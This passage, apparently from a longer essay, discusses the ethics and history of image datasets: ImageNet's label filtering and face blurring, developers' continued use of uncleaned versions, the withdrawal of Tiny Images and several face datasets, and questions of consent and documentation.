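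Luccioni and Crawford write that the twelve students judged whether images were offensive, but according to the ImageNet team, the students judged the names of categories. The difference explains how pornography could remain in a "safe" category. The word "model" is not offensive, and this filter did not check the pictures. The team had warned that classifying a label as safe did not make it ethical to infer that label from someone's appearance.

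Luccioni and Crawford conclude that labelling human identity from photographs is wrong in principle, whatever the categories. They call the practice "automated essentialism" because it assumes that a person has a fixed, visible essence. The objection is strong against the label "stranger", which describes a relation to somebody outside the picture, but it seems weaker against "skier", which may only report what someone is doing. The ImageNet team suggests replacing "basketball player" with a label for a person interacting with a basketball, which would answer much of the objection.

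Filtering ImageNet would not address consent, because the filters did not check whether the people pictured had agreed to be included. A picture of a gymnast could pass even if the gymnast didn't know about ImageNet. The team later blurred faces in the contest images to help protect such people. It found 562,626 faces, in about 17 per cent of the pictures. Models trained on the blurred pictures were only slightly less accurate. VentureBeat reported a plan to replace the original contest images with the blurred ones, but Luccioni and Crawford later found both versions on ImageNet's website.

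### Old versions in new models

A correction helps only if people use the corrected dataset. Luccioni and Crawford looked at 65 models in a popular public library of pretrained vision models, all trained on some version of the full ImageNet. Only one was trained on the cleaned version from 2021. Another 24 were trained on the 2011 version, which ImageNet no longer offered for download, and 38 on in-house copies made by Google or Microsoft. The remaining two were trained on a reduced version made by other researchers.

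The figure of one in 65 overstates the neglect, because most of the models were older than the cleaned dataset. Luccioni and Crawford count 20 models trained after its release, so one in 20 is the fairer figure. Those 20 belong to only five families, and each family probably reflects a single choice of dataset, which would mean that one group of developers in five switched. Five groups are too few to support a general rate, but the survey does establish that large companies continued to use the uncleaned data routinely.

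Luccioni and Crawford didn't ask developers why they kept using old versions. Some may not have known about the change. Others may have wanted to compare their models with earlier ones, which was BigScience's reason for using Common Crawl. A developer who switched to the cleaned version would have had fewer images and categories than competitors, and nobody could have told whether a difference in scores came from the model or the data.

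### Common ancestors and surviving copies

When people find a fault in one dataset, its ancestry can show them where else to look. The ImageNet team notes that several other image datasets also used WordNet. Tiny Images took its nouns from WordNet, so anyone who knew what had happened to ImageNet had reason to check Tiny Images for slurs.

In 2020 Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane published an audit that found offensive labels in the dataset 80 Million Tiny Images. Its creators, who had built it at MIT, withdrew it that June and asked people to stop using it and delete their copies. They explained that the pictures were too numerous to check by hand and, at 32 pixels square, too small for people to recognise offensive content reliably. The small size had made such a large collection practical. The audit also covered ImageNet, where, as Luccioni and Crawford report, Prabhu and Birhane found pornography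 and pictures of naked minors. They made their case by examining labels and pictures, and didn't need a full history of either dataset.

The benchmark CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled selection from Tiny Images, with ten categories of animals and vehicles. Researchers went on using it after Tiny Images was withdrawn over offensive labels. This seems reasonable, because a slur attached to other images in the collection doesn't make a photograph of a frog offensive. Rejecting the photograph because of where it came from would be a clear case of the genetic fallacy. If the complaint had been that the creators copied pictures without permission, it would have applied to the frog photograph as much as to the rest of the collection.

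Datasets of faces have been harder to withdraw. Crawford and Paglen describe how, in 2019, Duke University took down a dataset of surveillance footage of its students after research by Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace. The creators had broken the terms of their ethics approval by filming people in a public space and by publishing the data. Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, which held about 10 million pictures of 100,000 people, after a *Financial Times* investigation that drew on the same research, but a Microsoft spokesperson said only that "the research challenge is over".

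Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, followed these two datasets and Labeled Faces in the Wild through nearly a thousand papers that cite them. They found that researchers kept using the withdrawn data, often through copies and datasets derived from it. When creators take down a dataset without explaining why, someone who later finds a copy may have no way of knowing that anything was wrong.

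Withdrawal also makes historical work harder. Crawford and Paglen argue that once a dataset vanishes, nobody can trace its labels and assumptions in the systems built with it. But a public archive would continue to expose the people in the pictures, who never agreed to it. Crawford and Paglen leave the solution to future work. One possibility is to give vetted researchers supervised access and keep a public notice of what the dataset was and why its creators withdrew it. The notice would take little effort, and with one Dulhanty would not have had to guess about the website.

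### Historians, auditors, reporters and courts

Genealogical research is unlikely to have caused these removals. Denton and colleagues published their proposal in 2020 and their history of ImageNet in 2021, by which time ImageNet's creators had designed their filters and Microsoft had withdrawn its face dataset, MS-Celeb-1M. The effects of auditing and journalism are clearer. Tiny Images was taken down within days of an audit, and MS-Celeb-1M after a newspaper published two independent researchers' findings. Book authors obtained a settlement and a public account of Anthropic's methods through the courts.

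Historical work has had a clearer effect on other research. Luccioni and Crawford describe the 2021 genealogy as a starting point for their own study, in which they ask conferences and universities to review the ethics of datasets and to mark outdated versions. The filtering study is also partly historical. It traced each fault to a cause in ImageNet's construction, such as the choice of WordNet or the workers' tendency to say yes, and designed a remedy for it. This was easy because Fei-Fei Li and Jia Deng, who had built the dataset, worked on the study.

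Some dataset creators now avoid the problem of consent from the start. Luccioni and Crawford point to Casual Conversations, a dataset whose participants agreed to take part, were paid for their time and provided their own age and gender labels. A person's own statement is a better basis for a gender label than a stranger's guess.

It is less clear that documentation has improved in general. The European Union's disclosure requirement is the most definite recent change, because developers have to comply with it, whereas they can ignore a proposal for datasheets. But the refusals SOMO received when it asked about annotation services in 2025 suggest that large companies volunteer little beyond what the law requires.
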